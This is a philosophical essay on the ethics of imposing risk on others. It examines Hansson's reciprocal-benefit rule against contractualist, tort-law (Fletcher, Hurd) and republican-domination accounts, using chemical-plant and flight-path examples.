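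Endörfer argues that the ex ante view cannot support Kumar's demand for compensation. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths, each has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, and $500,000 would fully make up for the loss. Airlines could promise $500,000 to each person who is injured, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million, and Jeb, a risk-neutral farmer, would value them equally. He would prefer the advance payment if it were a dollar. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the dollar had already compensated him.

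Most people are risk-averse and might prefer the promise of $500,000, but Endörfer replies that a large enough advance payment would change their minds. A general duty to help the injured does not solve the problem either. A duty that covers only a trip to hospital is still callous. If the duty is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can permit the flights too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

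The answer is callous partly because nobody asked for Jeb's consent. If the airlines had offered him insurance and he had knowingly taken the dollar instead, holding him to that choice would be less harsh. Ex ante contractualists can say only that he would have had no good reason to refuse the dollar, which is a poor substitute for his consent.

Endörfer prefers the ex post view, which is less strict once it allows for compensation. If Jeb will receive enough to make up for his injury, the strongest remaining objection is the passengers' objection to stopping the flights, so the flights may continue. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, warns against confusing which risks to permit with who should pay for the harm. Endörfer has a reason to connect the two questions, since a promise to pay can remove an objection to permitting the risk. But money cannot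 compensate the dead. Endörfer can still let ambulances speed if this saves more lives than it takes, but holiday flights do not prevent deaths. He accepts that perhaps planes should not fly over people's homes if we can expect debris to kill someone.

He also needs a clearer account of when we can expect a death. He calls a harm foreseeable if each of n people has roughly a 1/n chance of suffering it, and treats this as equivalent to its being nearly certain that somebody will suffer it. But if the risks are independent, a 1/n chance for each person means only a 63 per cent chance that somebody is harmed, so the flu vaccine meets the first condition but not the second.

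### Did Hansson dismiss contract theories too quickly?

Fried thinks that every version of contractualism will eventually have to weigh some people's gains against other people's lives. In her example, a city is building a stadium. If it spends $1 million on safety, it can expect four passers-by to die during construction. Spending $10 million would reduce the number to two and $50 billion to one, but no sum would prevent every death. A strict ex post view would therefore forbid the stadium, because whoever dies would lose far more than any spectator would gain. Contractualists who permit it if the city takes reasonable precautions must say how much spending is reasonable. Most people would call $10 million reasonable and $50 billion absurd, but comparing undiscounted objections one at a time does not explain why. If 100 million taxpayers shared the larger bill, each would pay $500, and no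 single person's loss of $500 compares with a death. The ex ante view can explain the judgment by discounting the passers-by's objections, but it then comes close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis whenever people face similar risks.

Hansson was right that requiring universal consent would stop ordinary life, and that parties behind a veil of ignorance need a rule for choosing under risk that the contract does not provide. But he was too quick to treat universal consent and a contract behind a veil as the only options. Scanlon's contractualism does not require everyone to gamble by the same rule, and it lets people object to a risk because of who profits from it or how carefully others control it. Its defenders have not solved the mixture appraisal problem, though. They still have to derive the strength of an objection to a risk from the strength of an objection to the harm itself, and ex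 ante and ex post contractualists do this in incompatible ways.

Hansson also owes more to the contract tradition than his dismissal suggests. Like Scanlon, he wants anyone who puts a person at risk to justify the exposure to her in particular. His own answer to the exemption problem starts from the idea that people may expose one another to risks if each of them benefits, a step he describes as "in the spirit of social contract theory".

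## What is the exemption problem, and how does Hansson answer it?

Hansson starts from the person exposed to risk, not from the value of the possible outcomes. He proposes that everyone has "a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk of negative ..." through the actions of others. Negative impact includes damage to health or property. The exemption problem is to find the conditions under which other considerations override this right and someone may expose others to risk.

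The right not to be exposed to risk covers only risks from other people's actions, so neither lightning nor a climber who endangers only himself infringes it. It applies however small the probability of harm, because Hansson found no credible probability below which it could lapse. The careful driver and the drunk driver therefore both need an exemption to drive past the stranger's house, and a solution must explain why only the careful driver gets one.

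In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson recommends the right because it accounts for important moral intuitions. He does not deduce it from a deeper principle. He calls it one possible element of a solution, alongside closer attention to who imposes a risk and with what intentions, and to who receives the benefits.

### The burden of proof

Suppose a company wants to build a plant that will emit small amounts of a chemical near a woman's house. If officials only compare the plant's total benefits with its total risks, neither she nor the company has the burden of proof, and the side with the better estimate wins. But if she has a right not to be exposed, she needs to show only that the plant would put her at risk. The company must then show that it qualifies for an exemption, and it may not build if its case is inconclusive.

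The neighbour still needs some evidence of a risk. Scientists place the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists, which saves them from pursuing every false lead. If the company could demand scientific proof of harm before it had to justify anything, the burden would return to the neighbour. Hansson accepts the scientific standard for deciding what belongs in a textbook, but not for deciding what to do about a suspected danger. He thinks it would be irrational and indefensible for a decision-maker to ignore every early sign of danger that fell short of full proof.

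Hansson's encyclopedia entry gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. It is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was sound than to take off and find that it was not. Hansson still wants scientists to assess the evidence as carefully as they would for a textbook, but to adjust the level of proof they require to the practical decision. The neighbour would therefore need credible evidence that the chemical may be harmful, but would not have to wait for toxicologists to settle the matter.

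### Benefits to others and benefits to oneself

Hansson proposes a rule, finds a case that breaks it, and repairs it, until he reaches his answer in the fifth version. The first version allows exposing someone to a risk only if a benefit outweighs it. Since the benefit can go to anyone, a company may endanger one person to enrich another, as with the polluting factory in Sweden whose neighbours bore all the risk. Hansson wants a rule that respects each person's right not to be exploited by those who put her at risk.

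He then tries the opposite extreme, which permits an exposure only if the exposed person gets a benefit that outweighs her risk. Driving fails this test because Hansson gains nothing when strangers drive around Stockholm, but they might run him over, and their exhaust might make him ill. They gain nothing when he drives either. Under this rule, anyone could stop everyone else from driving, and similar complaints would put an end to almost all technology.

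Institutions use two rules for weighing risks against benefits, which Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) calls collectivist and individualist. Conventional risk analysts use the collectivist rule and accept an option if the total benefits to everyone are greater than the total risks. People who review the ethics of clinical trials use the individualist rule and ask whether each participant's risk is outweighed by benefits to that same participant. A woman could therefore have much stronger protection against a researcher who wants to give her a small dose of a chemical than against a factory that puts the same dose in her air.

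Hansson attributes this difference to traditional patterns of thought and social relations, not to any explicit argument. The difference also has a practical reason, since a researcher can leave out a patient who would not benefit, while a driver cannot leave out the residents of a street. That explains why hospitals can follow the stricter rule, but it does not show that the factory's neighbour deserves less consideration than a patient.

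### Exchanging risks

To permit traffic without permitting exploitation, Hansson lets people exchange risks. If others may endanger him by driving, he may endanger them in the same way, and he supposes that this arrangement benefits everyone. His third rule therefore permits exposing a person to a risk if, as before, she gets a benefit that outweighs it, or if the exposure belongs to a system in which several people face the same risk and she gains more from the system than she risks.

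The words "the same risk" make this rule too narrow. In Hansson's example, one person lives near a factory that makes product A and emits a chemical with a very small risk to health. A distant factory makes product B and emits other chemicals. The first person uses B but not A, while someone living near the distant factory uses A but not B. Each bears a risk from the production of something the other uses, and both may be better off than if neither factory existed. But the third rule forbids both factories because the two people face different risks. Hansson compares this to allowing people to exchange apples for apples but not apples for pears.

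His fourth rule removes this restriction and permits an exposure if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The exchange can involve more than two people. For example, the neighbours of a cement works might use electricity from a power station whose neighbours live in concrete houses, and longer chains could connect people who never learn of one another. Anyone who applies this rule must show that the system benefits each person it exposes, whereas utilitarians need only a positive total. The rule still allows exchanges that leave everybody better off, which a strict defender of rights could not accept.

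But a system can benefit everybody and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society with two classes of workers. The upper class leads a protected life and profits greatly from the system, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The fourth rule permits this because the lower class still benefits.

Hansson concludes that people exposed to risks can demand a fair share of the advantages of a social system of risk-taking, not just some advantage. His fifth rule, the reciprocal-benefit rule, therefore permits an exposure only if it is part of a system that is equitable and benefits the exposed person. He offers the rule as a preliminary proposal that needs further specification.

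Hansson words the rule differently in two texts. In 2004 he writes that nobody should be exposed to a risk *unless* it meets this condition, which makes the condition necessary but allows for other conditions. In the encyclopedia he writes that we can regard an exposure as acceptable *if* it meets the condition, which makes the condition sufficient. Under the 2004 wording, a company that belongs to a fair and beneficial system may still have to do more before it can expose anyone to risk.

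### One plant under five rules

To compare the rules, suppose the chemical plant imposes a risk on its neighbour that is as bad for her as losing 10 units of benefit. The plant gives her 4 units, perhaps through lower local taxes, and gives the rest of the town 100. She also gains 30 units from goods whose production endangers people elsewhere. The other members of this wider system, including the townspeople, gain 300 units between them after subtracting the risks they bear.

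| An exposure is permitted only if there is ... | Comparison | Result for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone | 4 + 100 = 104 against 10 | Permitted |
| a greater benefit to the exposed person | 4 against 10 | Forbidden |
| a greater benefit to her, or an advantageous system in which people share the same risk | 4 against 10 | Forbidden |
| a wider system that works to her advantage | 4 + 30 = 34 against 10 | Permitted |
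| an equitable system that works to her advantage | Her net gain of 24 against the others' 300 | Depends on how many others there are |

The neighbour's 30 units do not help the company under the third rule, because they come from different risks. Adding more houses next to the plant would not help either, because each resident would still bear 10 units of risk for 4 of benefit.

Under the fourth rule, we compare the whole system with its absence. The neighbour would be even better off if the town closed this plant and kept everything else, since she would then have 30 units instead of 24. But people near the other factories could demand the same. If they all succeeded, the 30 units would disappear too, and everyone would return to the society of stalemates that Hansson wants to avoid.

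We cannot apply the reciprocal-benefit rule until we know how many people share the 300 units. If there are ten others, each gains 30 on average, which is not much more than the neighbour's 24. If there are only two, each gains 150 on average, and the system starts to resemble the society with two classes. Hansson does not define a fair share in his 2004 paper. If it meant an equal share, the neighbour would be entitled to 324 ÷ 11 ≈ 29.5 units when there are ten others, so they would owe her about 5.5. When there are two others, she would be entitled to 324 ÷ 3 = 108 units, and they would owe her 84.

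The rule therefore need not force a choice between accepting the plant and closing it, since a transfer to the neighbour could make an unfair system fair. But an equal share may be too little for her if she bears most of the danger while the others bear none. The calculation also assumes that we can measure her fear of illness and somebody else's cheap cement on one scale, which is hard to do outside an invented example.

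### The rule of risk-benefit analysis

Hansson compares his rule with the dominant rule in risk analysis, under which a risk imposition is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total risks. Risk is measured as the disutility of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. This is the first of his five rules, with a method of measurement added. The plant passes easily, with a surplus of 104 − 10 = 94.

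Suppose the company builds more plants of the same kind, all next to the same woman. Each has a surplus of 94 when officials assess it separately, so each passes a standard risk-benefit analysis. With five plants, however, she bears 50 units of risk and receives 50 units of benefit, 20 from the plants (5 × 4) and 30 from elsewhere. The system no longer works to her advantage, so the reciprocal-benefit rule forbids the fifth plant even though it is no more dangerous than the first. To apply the rule, officials have to track risks and benefits for each person as well as each project.

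The two rules also require different arguments. Hansson imagines someone who wants to impose a risk on a Ms. Smith. Under the standard rule, that person need only give good reasons for accepting the risk, whoever bears it. Under Hansson's rule, the reasons must justify exposing Ms. Smith. An analyst could defend the first four plants with a single calculation, without considering her, but Hansson would say that the company owes her a justification.

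### Why not imagine a single owner?

A simpler proposal is the "single owner" test, which asks what one person would do if she owned everything the decision affects. She would receive all the benefits and bear all the costs, so she would build the plant, because 104 is more than 10. The test is attractive because a single owner cannot hold out for a better bargain against herself, which avoids the deadlock that results when every neighbour has a veto.

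But the single-owner test treats every risk to others as if it were a risk to oneself, and so leaves out what makes the exposure hard to justify. A single owner who loses 10 units in one place and gains 104 in another has gained 94, but the neighbour who loses 10 units and gains 4 has lost 6, and the town's profit does not compensate her. As Hansson remarks, it makes a moral difference whether somebody risks his own life or another person's to earn himself a fortune.

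A defender could reply that the surplus shows the town can afford to compensate the neighbour. If it gave her 7 of its 100 units, she would gain 11 in all for a risk of 10, and even Hansson's second rule would permit the plant. That is a good reason to pay her, but the plant passes the single-owner test whether or not anyone does, while Hansson's rule depends on what she actually receives.

### What the company still owes

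If the system is fair and benefits the neighbour, the company may expose her to the risk. But her right still exists, like the right of the pie's owner. Hansson and Peterson use the term "residual obligations" for what people owe to those whose rights they have permissibly infringed. They developed the idea for conflicts between an individual's right against involuntary risks and the right of industries and other large organisations to carry out risky activities. They think residual obligations can at least partly overcome this conflict.

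In *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies*, Peterson and Hansson (2004) apply this idea to disputes over new plants that endanger people who live nearby. They argue that all five main kinds of residual obligation are relevant. We might apply them to the neighbour of the chemical plant as follows.

The company would owe her compensation if the chemical made her ill, and perhaps also for a fall in the value of her house. To meet its obligation to communicate, it would have to tell her what the plant emits and what to do if there is a leak. The obligation to improve would require it to keep looking for ways to reduce the danger. A filter that was too expensive when the plant opened might be cheap ten years later, and the company could not then refuse to install it on the ground that the original risk had been acceptable. The exemption would thus depend on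 the company continuing to meet these obligations.

The search for knowledge matters because a chemical can harm many people even if no study can detect the harm. A company that stopped monitoring its emissions once it had permission to build would leave the neighbour with a danger that nobody understood. The obligation to have an appropriate attitude is harder to enforce, but failures to meet it are easy to recognise. Managers who paid every claim promptly but joked about the people next door would not have met all their obligations to the neighbour.

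These obligations specify what the company owes its neighbour, which the reciprocal-benefit rule leaves open. Most of her benefits come from people unconnected with the plant, so those benefits can help to explain why she may be exposed but not what this company must do for her. Even in a perfectly fair system, the company would wrong her if it hid its emissions from her. Hansson and Peterson hold that the exposure is acceptable only if the company meets these obligations, which fits the version of the rule that states only a necessary condition.

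The obligations suit a company, which can write to everyone within a mile of its plant, better than an ordinary driver, who cannot explain himself to each pedestrian he passes. Public institutions have to meet much of the obligation on drivers' behalf by requiring insurance, publishing accident statistics and improving the roads. An advantage of Hansson's appeal to a social system is that it can include such institutions.

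### Justice and influence

Much of the reciprocal-benefit rule depends on what "equitable" means, and Hansson says more about this in his later work. The encyclopedia entry adds that we can require the system to include ways to eliminate, or compensate for, social inequalities that disease and disability cause. Equal rules are not enough. If everyone may drive and everyone breathes the exhaust, a woman with severe asthma bears a greater risk than her neighbours, and a man who is too ill to drive benefits less from being allowed to. A fair system might reduce the pollution she breathes and subsidise taxis for him.

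Hansson's 2013 book, *The Ethics of Risk*, changes the demand for justice in a different way, asking for a social practice of risk-taking that persistently seeks justice instead of one that is already equitable. No existing society distributes risks and benefits with complete fairness, so if the 2004 rule required perfect equity, it would forbid almost every exposure until the whole of society was reformed. The later version can permit the chemical plant in an imperfect society, provided that people there are making a continuing effort to correct unfair burdens. Promising reform without attempting it would not meet this condition.

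The book also requires that the practice work to the exposed person's advantage and that she accept it in fact by using its advantages. This acceptance is a weaker condition than the individual consent that contract theorists sought. The neighbour need not have agreed to the plant, but she must take part in the exchange that is supposed to benefit her.

Finally, Hansson requires that people have a say in the risks they face. Even a just distribution would not guarantee this, because benevolent planners could give each person a fair share of risks and benefits without asking anybody's opinion. An exposed person must therefore have as much influence over her exposure as everyone similarly exposed can have without losing the social benefits that justify the exposure.

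Suppose the neighbour asks for a veto over the plant. If she has one, everyone who lives near a similar plant must have one too, and the factories that supply her 30 units might never open, so she is not entitled to it. Suppose instead that she asks for a vote on when the plant may release its emissions, or for a seat on the committee that inspects it. If the people near every other plant could have the same power without any serious loss of production, the company must grant it to her, even if its managers could run the plant more conveniently without her.

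Under this requirement, the neighbour's influence depends on what everyone in her position could have, not on how hard she can bargain. A rich district with good lawyers could not use its influence to send every plant to a poor district, because the poor district's residents would be entitled to the same influence over where the plants go.

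## Does the reciprocal-benefit rule permit and forbid the right things?

We calculated that the chemical plant's neighbour gained 24 units from the system of risk-taking by comparing her life in that system with her life without it. Hansson seems to make the same comparison. He writes that for the lower class in his unjust society the system is "only marginally better than living outside of society", and he still counts this as an advantage. This standard is very low because life outside society has no hospitals or clean water, so almost any government could show that its citizens gain from the risks it allows. The standard is lowest for those who depend most on others. A woman who needs a ventilator would die at once outside society, so any system that keeps her alive works to her advantage, however much it pollutes her air.

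We could instead compare the plant with how things are now. The company would then not be allowed to build, because the neighbour is better off now than she would be once the plant opened. This protects her, but it also protects anyone who benefits from an existing injustice. If a city has always burned its rubbish in a poor district, moving the incinerator to a rich district would make the residents there worse off than they are now, so they could block the move.

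We could also compare a system with the best one that people could actually set up. Suppose that a filter would reduce the neighbour's risk from 10 units to 2, leaving her with 32 units, and lower everyone else's combined total from 300 units to 295. She has a good case for demanding the filter. But the best system for her might put the plant beside somebody else's house, and if everyone may hold out for the system that suits them best, we are back to the society of stalemates.

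The rule works better if its two conditions use different comparisons. A system works to the neighbour's advantage if it leaves her better off than she would be if nobody exchanged risks. It is equitable only if no other workable system would make its worst-off people better off without leaving somebody else as badly off as those people are now. The unfiltered plant then works to her advantage but is not equitable. Hansson does not spell this out, but it fits his reason for demanding justice, which was to exclude a system that left the lower class barely better off than they would be outside society.

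### Recklessness inside a useful system

A drunk driver could also appeal to the rule. Traffic brings the stranger food and ambulances, and his drive is part of the traffic, so he exposed her to a risk within a system that works to her advantage. Or suppose a bored manager at the chemical plant releases some gas to watch the cloud, and the danger is as bad for the neighbour as losing 5 units. She still gains 19 units from the system as a whole.

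One reply is that a system of risk-taking includes rules as well as activities. Traffic benefits the stranger partly because it has speed limits and laws against drunk driving, and a driver who breaks those laws is not taking part in the system that justifies the stranger's exposure to risk. This reply handles the cases of the drunk driver and the manager, but not dangers that the rules allow. People in a country with no law against drunk driving might still be better off with cars than without them, in which case the reciprocal-benefit rule would permit drunk driving there.

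We therefore also have to ask whether the system needs exposures of this kind. If everybody stopped driving drunk, the stranger would keep her food and ambulances and would be safer. If every factory like the chemical plant closed, the neighbour would lose the 30 units that justify her exposure. The filter is a harder case, because the system could do without unfiltered plants, but other people would lose something. A loss of 5 units seems reasonable and a loss of 5,000 does not, so somebody has to weigh one group's loss against another person's danger. This is a limited step back towards the weighing of totals that Hansson wanted to replace, because it only settles how to run a system that must in any case benefit everyone it exposes.

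Drawing the boundary widely causes a different problem. Oberdiek also tests a risky activity by what each person gains and loses from it, so he needs an answer to the Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern transport. In his Jotwell review, Simons explains that Oberdiek considers all activities with the same risk profile together, so that even people who take no part in a particular practice benefit from "imposing risk as such". The farmer presumably lights fires and keeps horses, which also endanger other people. Simons finds the reply promising but suspects that it brings back the adding up of different people's gains. His suspicion seems justified. The fires and horses show only that the farmer cannot demand a world without risk. He would keep them even if nobody flew, so they don't show that he gains anything from aeroplanes.

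Steigleder separates the question of which risks a person may impose from whether a society exposes some of its members inappropriately. He thinks we probably have to answer the question about individuals first. Hansson starts with the social system and judges individual exposures by it. Neither order seems right for every case. We can see what is wrong with drunk driving without knowing how the people it endangers fare in society. But to see what is wrong with building a fifth chemical plant next to the same house, we have to consider the other four.

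### Fletcher's reciprocity of risk

Legal scholars discussed reciprocal risks long before Hansson did. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) proposed that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from non-reciprocal risks, which are greater than the risks the victims themselves impose and of a different order. He was asking who should bear the loss when a risk leads to injury, not which risks people may impose, and many of his cases concern lawful and sensible activities.

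If an aeroplane crashes into a house, the aeroplane's owner must pay even if nobody was careless, because people in houses do not create a comparable danger to aeroplanes. If two aeroplanes collide, liability requires negligence, because each endangered the other about equally. Similarly, a person who keeps a wild animal is liable for the damage it does, while the risks from ordinary pets roughly cancel out across a neighbourhood.

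Fletcher uses the idea to connect two well-known but seemingly unrelated cases. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a landowner's new reservoir broke through an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain sensibly kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm, causing $500 of damage. Both defendants had to pay. Fletcher thinks the results would have been different if the reservoir had been in a textile district full of dams and mills, or if two ships had tied up to the same buoy, because the parties would then have endangered each other in the same way.

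The theory also covers negligence. Drivers accept some danger from one another, but a negligent driver creates more than that, so the extra risk is non-reciprocal. Fletcher contrasts this with what he calls the paradigm of reasonableness, under which victims must bear their own losses whenever the activity that injured them does society more good than harm. A family whose roof was destroyed by a falling aeroplane would then have to pay for the repair themselves because flying is useful to other people.

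Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that the main thesis of Fletcher's article is incoherent. Fletcher bases liability on everyone's right to roughly the same degree of security. But the owner of an ocelot, a small wildcat, makes his neighbours less secure as soon as he brings it home, whether or not it ever bites anyone. If unequal security is the wrong, Hurd argues, he should pay for the risk itself and not just for the bites. Fletcher could borrow a reply from Handfield and Pisciotta, who treat a promise to pay for any future injury as compensation for the risk. An owner who is liable for every bite has in effect made his neighbours that promise.

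Hurd also doubts that anyone could compare the risks. A man with a pit bull seems to endanger a neighbour whose only pets are goldfish, but she may own a tractor that could roll downhill, a pond that could flood his garden and a store of poison that could kill his dog. To decide whether the dog makes their risks unequal, a court would have to add up all the risks that each imposes on the other.

Her most serious objection is that we have no principled way to decide which risks are of the same kind. If "risks from above" counts as a kind, it includes the risks from ocelots, which pounce from high places, a heavy safe hanging over the pavement, golfers, and people who keep pigeons. If we describe risks more specifically, no two are alike. Fletcher saw the difficulty himself. The risks from a dog and a cat presumably offset each other, but he wondered whether the same is true of a car and a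 bicycle, or of one man who plays baseball in the street and another who hunts quail in the woods behind his house.

### Exchanging unlike risks

Hansson compares the risks a person bears with her own benefits, not with the risks she imposes. He therefore avoids the problem of sorting risks into kinds, and the goldfish owner would not need to show that a dog bite resembles a flood.

The two theories also treat shared recklessness differently. Hurd suggests that speeding on Californian motorways and using a phone at the wheel may be so common that drivers impose these risks on one another equally. On Fletcher's theory, a driver who injures another in this way would then not be liable. On Hansson's, it matters whether these habits work to anyone's advantage. Most drivers would probably be better off if nobody, including themselves, used a phone at the wheel.

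Hurd's point about adding everything up still applies, and it is a bigger problem for Hansson, who needs to know people's benefits as well as their risks. Nobody could keep such an account for each citizen. But a government could look for people whose position may be unfair, such as those who live near several plants or do unusually dangerous work, and examine the system from their point of view. Steigleder's question about which groups a society inappropriately exposes to risk would be a good place to start.

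Hansson's and Fletcher's rules can both hold, since Hansson's concerns whether a risk may be imposed and Fletcher's concerns who pays for the harm. Hansson's rule might permit flights over a house because the family gains from the wider system, and Fletcher's would still make the airline pay for damage to the roof. Yunmeng Cai's proposal, which Endörfer discusses, combines permission and payment in one principle, under which people may impose a risk only with a guarantee that they will compensate its victims well enough to reduce the harm to a reasonable extent.

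### People who cannot reciprocate

Hansson's rule requires that a person exposed to risk benefit, but the benefit does not have to be permission to impose risks in return. If it did, nobody could drive past a newborn baby or a man paralysed from the neck down, because they endanger almost nobody. Babies meet Hansson's requirement because they benefit from a system that brings them food and doctors.

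People who impose no risks have a stronger claim to other benefits, because permission to drive is worth nothing to someone who cannot use it. In his review, Simons says that pedestrians who never drive are more vulnerable than drivers, and complains that Oberdiek largely neglects the limits that distributive justice might place on such risks. Hansson's demand that a fair system make up for disease and disability would help the paralysed man, and the same reasoning applies to children. Hansson's later requirement that people accept the system by using its advantages suits children less well. A baby who drinks clean water has not accepted the system, so her guardians would have to judge whether it is good for her.

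Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, is a harder case because he could reciprocate but gains nothing from flying. Endörfer points out that in many real cases, one group can expect to gain from an activity while another can expect only to lose. Jeb may gain from the wider system through medicines or a market for his crops. If he does not, the rule forbids the flights until somebody makes him better off. Since his risk is tiny, a small annual payment and a promise of full compensation might be enough.

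Future generations cannot endanger us, and we cannot ask them what they want. Hansson's chains of exchange offer a partial answer because they can connect people who never meet. Each generation inherits dangers and benefits from its predecessors and passes others on. People who bury radioactive waste also leave behind roads, medicines and knowledge, and the exchange could be fair if their descendants inherit a balance of benefits and dangers at least as good as the one those people inherited.

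This answer has two weaknesses. First, our descendants' benefits might come from medical research and their dangers from our waste, so we would have to show that the benefits depended on producing the waste. Second, large decisions about energy affect which people meet and have children. The people living near the waste in a thousand years might never have been born if we had chosen differently, which makes it hard to say that our choice left them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. To avoid it, Hansson would need to compare positions rather than particular people, by asking how well off whoever lives there will be.

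### Whose fear counts?

A five-year-old killed by a careful driver may have lost far more from traffic than she gained. If the rule required that everybody actually gain more than they lose, it would forbid driving, so "works to her advantage" has to refer to people's prospects. Somebody must then judge whether a given benefit is worth a given chance of death, and people disagree about this.

Suppose two men live equally close to the chemical plant and have the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal illness. One would happily accept this risk in return for lower taxes, but the other lies awake worrying about it and would not accept it for any sum. If each man's own judgement is final, the anxious one can stop the plant, and anyone who wants more money from the company has a reason to refuse too. If officials decide, they may tell him that he benefits from something he dreads. That fits badly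 with Hansson's wish to treat each exposed person as "a sovereign individual".

Endörfer explains that contractualists appeal to standpoints, the reasons that people in certain circumstances normally have for wanting things. Anyone who lives beside a chemical plant has good reason to want to sleep at night and to avoid a disease that nobody fully understands. Hansson also thinks that people can reasonably doubt the experts. We could therefore require a system to benefit even the more cautious people within a reasonable range, without giving a veto to someone whom no evidence or benefit could satisfy. Lost sleep would count as a burden in its own right, and the company might reduce it cheaply by publishing its measurements or letting residents inspect the plant.

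The limits of a reasonable range are vague, and companies should not be the ones to set them, because they have an interest in calling their critics unreasonable. But people also have to draw vague limits when they judge whether a driver was careful enough, and they can still recognise clear cases.

### Is "equitable" doing all the work?

Many of these replies depend on fairness. It is the reason the unfiltered plant is forbidden, the ventilator patient is protected and the paralysed man may take a taxi. A critic could object that Hansson has told us to impose risks only when it is fair to do so, which we already knew.

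Hansson's rule requires more than fairness, though fairness decides most of the difficult cases. Without the fairness requirement, the rule would still forbid endangering one person purely for the benefit of others, which the standard rule of risk analysis allows. If the rule required only fairness, a town could expose all its residents equally to a poisonous gas that did nobody any good. Hansson's rule forbids this because it also requires that the people exposed benefit.

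Fairness cannot simply mean equal risk. We usually want more money or food as well as a fair division of it, but we want less risk, and the fairest division of risk may not be the safest. Suppose that 100 trained electricians repair the power lines of a company with 1,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work in a given year. The expected number of deaths is 0.1. If all 1,000 employees took turns, they would share the risk equally, and each might have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying. But the expected number of deaths would double to 0.2, because most of them would be inexperienced.

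A better approach is to ask first whether the repairs are worth the danger and how to make them as safe as possible, and then what the company owes those who face more danger than others. The electricians could choose the work freely and receive better equipment, higher pay and good insurance. The company would then have a reasonable answer if they asked why they should face more danger than a clerk, even though their chances of dying would still be higher.

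Hansson's rule still leaves open how large a share of the benefits the people exposed to risk should receive. If the neighbour of the chemical plant gains much less than everyone else, an egalitarian will object, but someone who thinks fairness only requires everyone to have enough may not. A follower of Rawls will ask whether another arrangement would give the neighbour more. The rule cannot settle this disagreement, so officials would need a theory of distributive justice before they could apply it. They would also need one for taxes and schools, so this is not a special objection to Hansson, but it does make his solution to the exemption problem incomplete.

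### Gaining from a risk and still being dominated

In March 2020, cleaners complained that their employers had not told them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the offices they were sent into. One cleaner, Ms Carrion, said she would not have gone to work if she had known. She did not catch the virus, and she had reason to want the job. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that she was wronged anyway, because her safety depended on what her employers chose to do. They argue the same about residents of Chandler, Arizona, where companies tested self-driving cars on public streets without consulting them.

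The argument relies on the republican idea of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop. On this view, people are free only if nobody else has unchecked power over their choices. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, uses the old example of a slave with a lenient master. The slave may be able to do almost anything, but only because the master allows it, so the slave is still not free. Such power is called domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm apply the idea to people who can expose others to risk at will and with impunity, especially when those exposed cannot easily leave, such as a cleaner who would lose her income if she left.

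The complaint stands even if no harm follows and the employer never uses the power again. People who live at somebody else's mercy have to watch for danger and may have to please those who could endanger them. Maheshwari and Nyholm cite an example from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit of a person so afraid of attack in the street that she always takes taxis or stays at home. Either precaution burdens her, and if she is never attacked, the precaution may be why.

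The complaint can remain even when the person exposed benefits or the risk is reciprocal. Ms Carrion's wages do not give her any control over her safety, and a pay rise would leave her just as dependent. Two drunk drivers who endanger each other equally still each take power over the other's life. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore add to Hansson's rule the condition that the social system or personal interaction in which the exposure occurs must not involve domination.

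As Maheshwari and Nyholm state it, the condition is too strict. Anyone who throws a frisbee in a park or drives a car endangers others at their own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that these acts may involve a little domination but that other considerations often outweigh it. This is sensible, but it means that domination counts against an exposure without always ruling it out. They also say that domination comes in degrees, so they could instead require people who impose serious risks to answer to those they expose.

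Pettit reports that Niko Kolodny has challenged the role republicans give to non-domination in deciding what the state should do. Kolodny thinks people really object to standing below others in a hierarchy. The two views differ about the drunk drivers, who are equals, but both support Ms Carrion's case for a say in her own safety, so her case does not depend on accepting Pettit's whole theory of freedom.

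The cleaners could use Hansson's later requirement of equal influence to demand information, masks and a say in who cleans which offices. But as the example of the lenient master suggests, that requirement may not make their influence secure. A kind employer could set up a safety committee, follow all its advice and still be free to abolish it next week. Republicans would want a law or a union contract to protect the committee, so that the cleaners' influence did not depend on the employer's kindness.

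*Imposing Risks*, which also draws on Pettit, describes exploitation as another way in which exposing people to risk can create a bad relationship. Someone may take unfair advantage of a person's vulnerability even though the deal leaves her better off, as when a company offers a desperate town very little money to accept a toxic dump. Hansson's demand for a fair share already covers much of this. It is less clear that it covers domination, since a dominated person may receive a fair wage.

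Maheshwari and Nyholm admit that domination does not explain every wrongful risk. One of their examples is a parent who smokes in a small flat shared with children. Small children cannot have the independence that Pettit describes, so the smoking must be wrong for some other reason. Hansson's rule explains the wrong well if we ask whether the system needs the exposure. The children benefit greatly from their parent's care, but the parent could provide the same care without exposing them to smoke.

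### What would defeat the rule?

These objections are more serious for one version of Hansson's rule than for the other. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a sufficient condition, so Ms Carrion's case defeats it unless "equitable" already excludes unchecked power. The drunk driver case also defeats it, unless Hansson limits the system to exposures that it needs. The 2004 version states only a necessary condition, so Hansson can accept both cases as reasons to add further conditions. He can also fix the baseline and allow for reasonable differences in people's fear without changing the main idea.

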